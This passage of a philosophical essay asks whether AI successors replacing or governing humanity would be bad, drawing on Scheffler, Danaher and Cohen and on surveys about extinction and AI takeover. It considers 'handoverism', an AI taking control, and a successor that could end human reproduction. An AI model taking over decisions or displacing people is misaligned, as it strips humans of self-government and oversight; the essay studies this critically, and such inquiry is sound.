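3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that such lives will continue.
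4. Creating artificial offspring would do this better than having biological children.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher means beings such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, who would perceive the world much as we do and share many of our values, but be less vulnerable to disease. He doesn't claim that we must create them, all things considered, and he allows that we could also have children. His argument is about making the lives of people alive now more meaningful, while Shiller's is about the welfare of those who come later.

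Having both human and artificial descendants could make it more likely that someone carries on. If each line had a 90 percent chance of lasting, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one lasted would be 99 percent. But the risks might not be independent, because the artificial line could end the human one. That outcome would still count as a success if the only criterion were whether anyone human-like survives.

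Danaher's fourth step also assumes that we need future people to have a similar way of thinking and similar values, but not to belong to our species. He supports this with the infertility case, which disturbs us even though the missing future people wouldn't be our relatives. The case suggests that we care about more than our own relatives, but we can't learn from it whether we need *humans*, because nobody at all comes after the last generation. For that, we would have to imagine a version in which everyone is infertile but friendly androids will live on in the cities. Some people would probably find this a great comfort, and others would find it eerie.

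Their answers would depend on which projects they cared about. Science would be the easiest for a successor to carry on, and if the successor understood the universe better than we do, a physicist might die happier knowing that it would finish her work. But cancer research, Scheffler's leading example, is a poor fit because a successor could find the cure long after everyone who might have needed it had died.

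With **art**, much depends on whether the successor has experiences. It could perform every Bach cantata perfectly and feel nothing. Danaher replies that we can't be certain other humans are conscious either, so we should judge by behavior in both cases. But we have better evidence about other humans, because they have brains like ours and share our evolutionary history. A machine trained on human writing might talk about being moved by music simply because humans do.

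**Remembrance** might improve under a successor. Most people's great-grandchildren know hardly anything about them, but a successor could remember every farmer in a valley. Scheffler thinks we find comfort in leaving behind people who value their relationships with us, because the future then seems less full of strangers. A digital mind that had been a farmer's friend for thirty years might give the farmer that comfort, but a complete file in an archive wouldn't.

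Other projects can't be handed over. A family line can include adopted children, and perhaps some families would come to include an android, but a successor's wisdom wouldn't give someone grandchildren with her mother's laugh. Some religions are addressed to humans, or to a particular people. Christians believe that God became human, and Jews see themselves as partners in a covenant. A successor could preserve the texts and recite the prayers, but only believers could decide whether the religion was now addressed to it, and there might be none left.

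**Self-government** is different because people can lose it without dying out. Teslo worries about this loss in her November 2026 essay, written three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. She found that many people there regard "handoverism", in which humanity survives but an AI decides its direction, as one of the better outcomes. She singles out Scott Alexander's version, in which people would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once they were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

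Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also worries that nobody has satisfactorily explained how people would remain useful to one another. Alexander's version answers part of this, since a benevolent AI might choose to leave people many decisions. But if the AI can take those decisions back whenever it disagrees, people govern only with its permission. It could improve their lives without preserving their self-government, as a competent colonial governor might improve a town's roads and schools.

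The handover could also fulfil people's wish that something be done while frustrating their wish to help do it, though the two wishes usually go together. If a successor cures cancer next week, a researcher who wanted both should be delighted that the disease is gone but will be disappointed to have had no part in curing it, even though humanity has a long future. Scheffler's cases concern projects that fail because nobody is left, while Teslo is partly concerned with projects that succeed without us.

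### What people say they want

Psychologists have begun asking people how they feel about human extinction, something philosophers have often guessed at. In an early study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78 percent of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. They also felt strongly that we need to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

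The psychologists then adapted a question of Parfit's. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Participants who chose the latter found extinction *uniquely* bad, beyond the additional deaths.

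The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
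| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become unable to have children, and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, and survivors' descendants would have a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

When nobody was killed, the British percentage doubled. The American increase was smaller and just missed statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims and so pay less attention to the loss of the future. Scheffler used the infertility case for a similar reason, to see what would remain of our dismay without the early deaths. The British result partly supports him, though he predicted despair and the study measured only how people compared outcomes.

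The utopia result is harder to apply to a successor. Participants read that people would suffer far less and be much happier, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. A happy successor that kept our libraries would prevent much of that loss. The study doesn't show whether participants cared about happiness and culture themselves or about humans being the ones to have them.

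*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys of 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024, all recruited online. In each sample, between 66 and 70 percent said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 6 and 9 percent said it would be good, and between 21 and 27 percent chose "neither". The share answering "bad" was lower than in 2019, perhaps partly because the earlier question offered only "bad" and "not bad".

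Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. A successor that preserved human knowledge and killed nobody would avoid the loss of progress and the painful deaths. Most participants had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge a peaceful succession.

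Polls about AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly measure whether people are worried. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69 percent of 1,509 US adults were concerned about AI dominating humans. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52 percent of 1,004 registered voters interviewed in early 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

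These figures don't show that worry fell. Verasight let people say they were "somewhat concerned", and 28 percent did. Without them, the share who were concerned is 41 percent. Fox News offered no middle option, so mildly worried people had to call themselves either very concerned or not very concerned.

Later polls measured concern about AI's threat to human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about this potential threat. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 US adults for Politico, in which 17 percent thought AI would almost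 certainly destroy humanity and another 46 percent saw a significant or moderate risk.

Being concerned about something usually implies not wanting it, but these questions mix how bad people think an outcome would be with how likely they think it is. Someone who would hate to see humanity replaced but thinks it impossible could truthfully say she isn't concerned. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which over half of the US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which is a more direct measure of preference. But people could oppose it because they worry about jobs or distrust the companies.

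*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, has the same limitation. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a researcher who welcomed a successor and one who dreaded it could both answer 10 percent. The question also combines extinction with loss of control, which Teslo and many others would want to separate.

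Only guesses exist about researchers' attitudes to replacement. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary that warns against utilitarians in the industry, reports estimates by Andrew Critch. He thinks that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 percent because AI will be morally superior and the universe better off. Critch knows the field well, but people who hold such views may hide them from him, and vivid remarks at parties may make the views seem more common than they are.

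None of these surveys includes a question about whether replacement by AI would be good or bad. A survey with that question would need at least four versions. In two of them the successors would kill people, and in the other two people would freely stop having children. Within each pair, one version would describe the successors as conscious and happy, and the other would leave their experiences unknown. If most objections disappeared when nobody was killed, people would mainly be objecting to murder. If many also disappeared when the successors were happy, people would have been worried about a universe without conscious experience. The opposition that remained in the gentlest version would be the best measure of how much people want humanity itself to continue.

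Even then, the results would show only how strong and how common the wish is. Participants would be predicting their feelings about something they had never faced, and the American and Chinese samples leave out most of the world. If 70 percent of people want humanity to continue, a successor can work out how many people it would disappoint, but it would still need a moral argument to decide how much their disappointment should count against the interests of digital minds.

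### Whether the successor shares the reason

Suppose the people in the valley are right that humanity is worth continuing. On Scheffler's account, their present lives depend on a human future, so a successor that took that future away would damage those lives at once. If it announced that this year's babies would be the last, forty thousand people would be in the same position as the characters in James's novel. An impartial successor would have a reason not to take that future away, even if it saw nothing special in humanity.

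The successor couldn't remove this reason by keeping its plan secret. As Danaher notes, Scheffler thinks we wouldn't expect to preserve the value of our lives by taking a pill that made us falsely believe in a human future. People who plant an orchard for their grandchildren want there to be grandchildren, not just to believe in them. But the reason comes from people who are counting on the future, so once they have died it can be no stronger than whatever claims the dead still have.

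Cohen's conservatism could give the successor a longer-lasting reason to preserve humanity. If humanity were like his old eraser, valuable only to those with a history with it, the successor could ignore it once nobody was attached to it. But if humanity is more like the painting, the successor has a reason to preserve it without loving it or belonging to it, just as an atheist can have a reason not to demolish a temple. Frick's view has the same implication, because something valuable for its own sake remains valuable when a stranger takes charge of it.

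If Lenman is right, these reasons belong to human generations, and the successor isn't part of them. It wouldn't share a parent's reason to want grandchildren, but it could still recognize how much they mean to the parent. That would count against preventing the townspeople from having children, but it would give the successor much less reason to care whether humans existed a thousand years after the last parent had died.

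In most cases, the successor only has to let humanity continue. People who want children will have them if it leaves them enough water, land and company. The vault would require more of the successor, which would have to bring humans back after the last one died. Cohen's reason to keep what exists doesn't obviously extend to re-creating what is gone, although the frozen cells make it unclear whether humanity would be completely gone. A seed bank that holds the last grains of an old wheat variety has kept it from being lost, but only if someone may eventually plant them.
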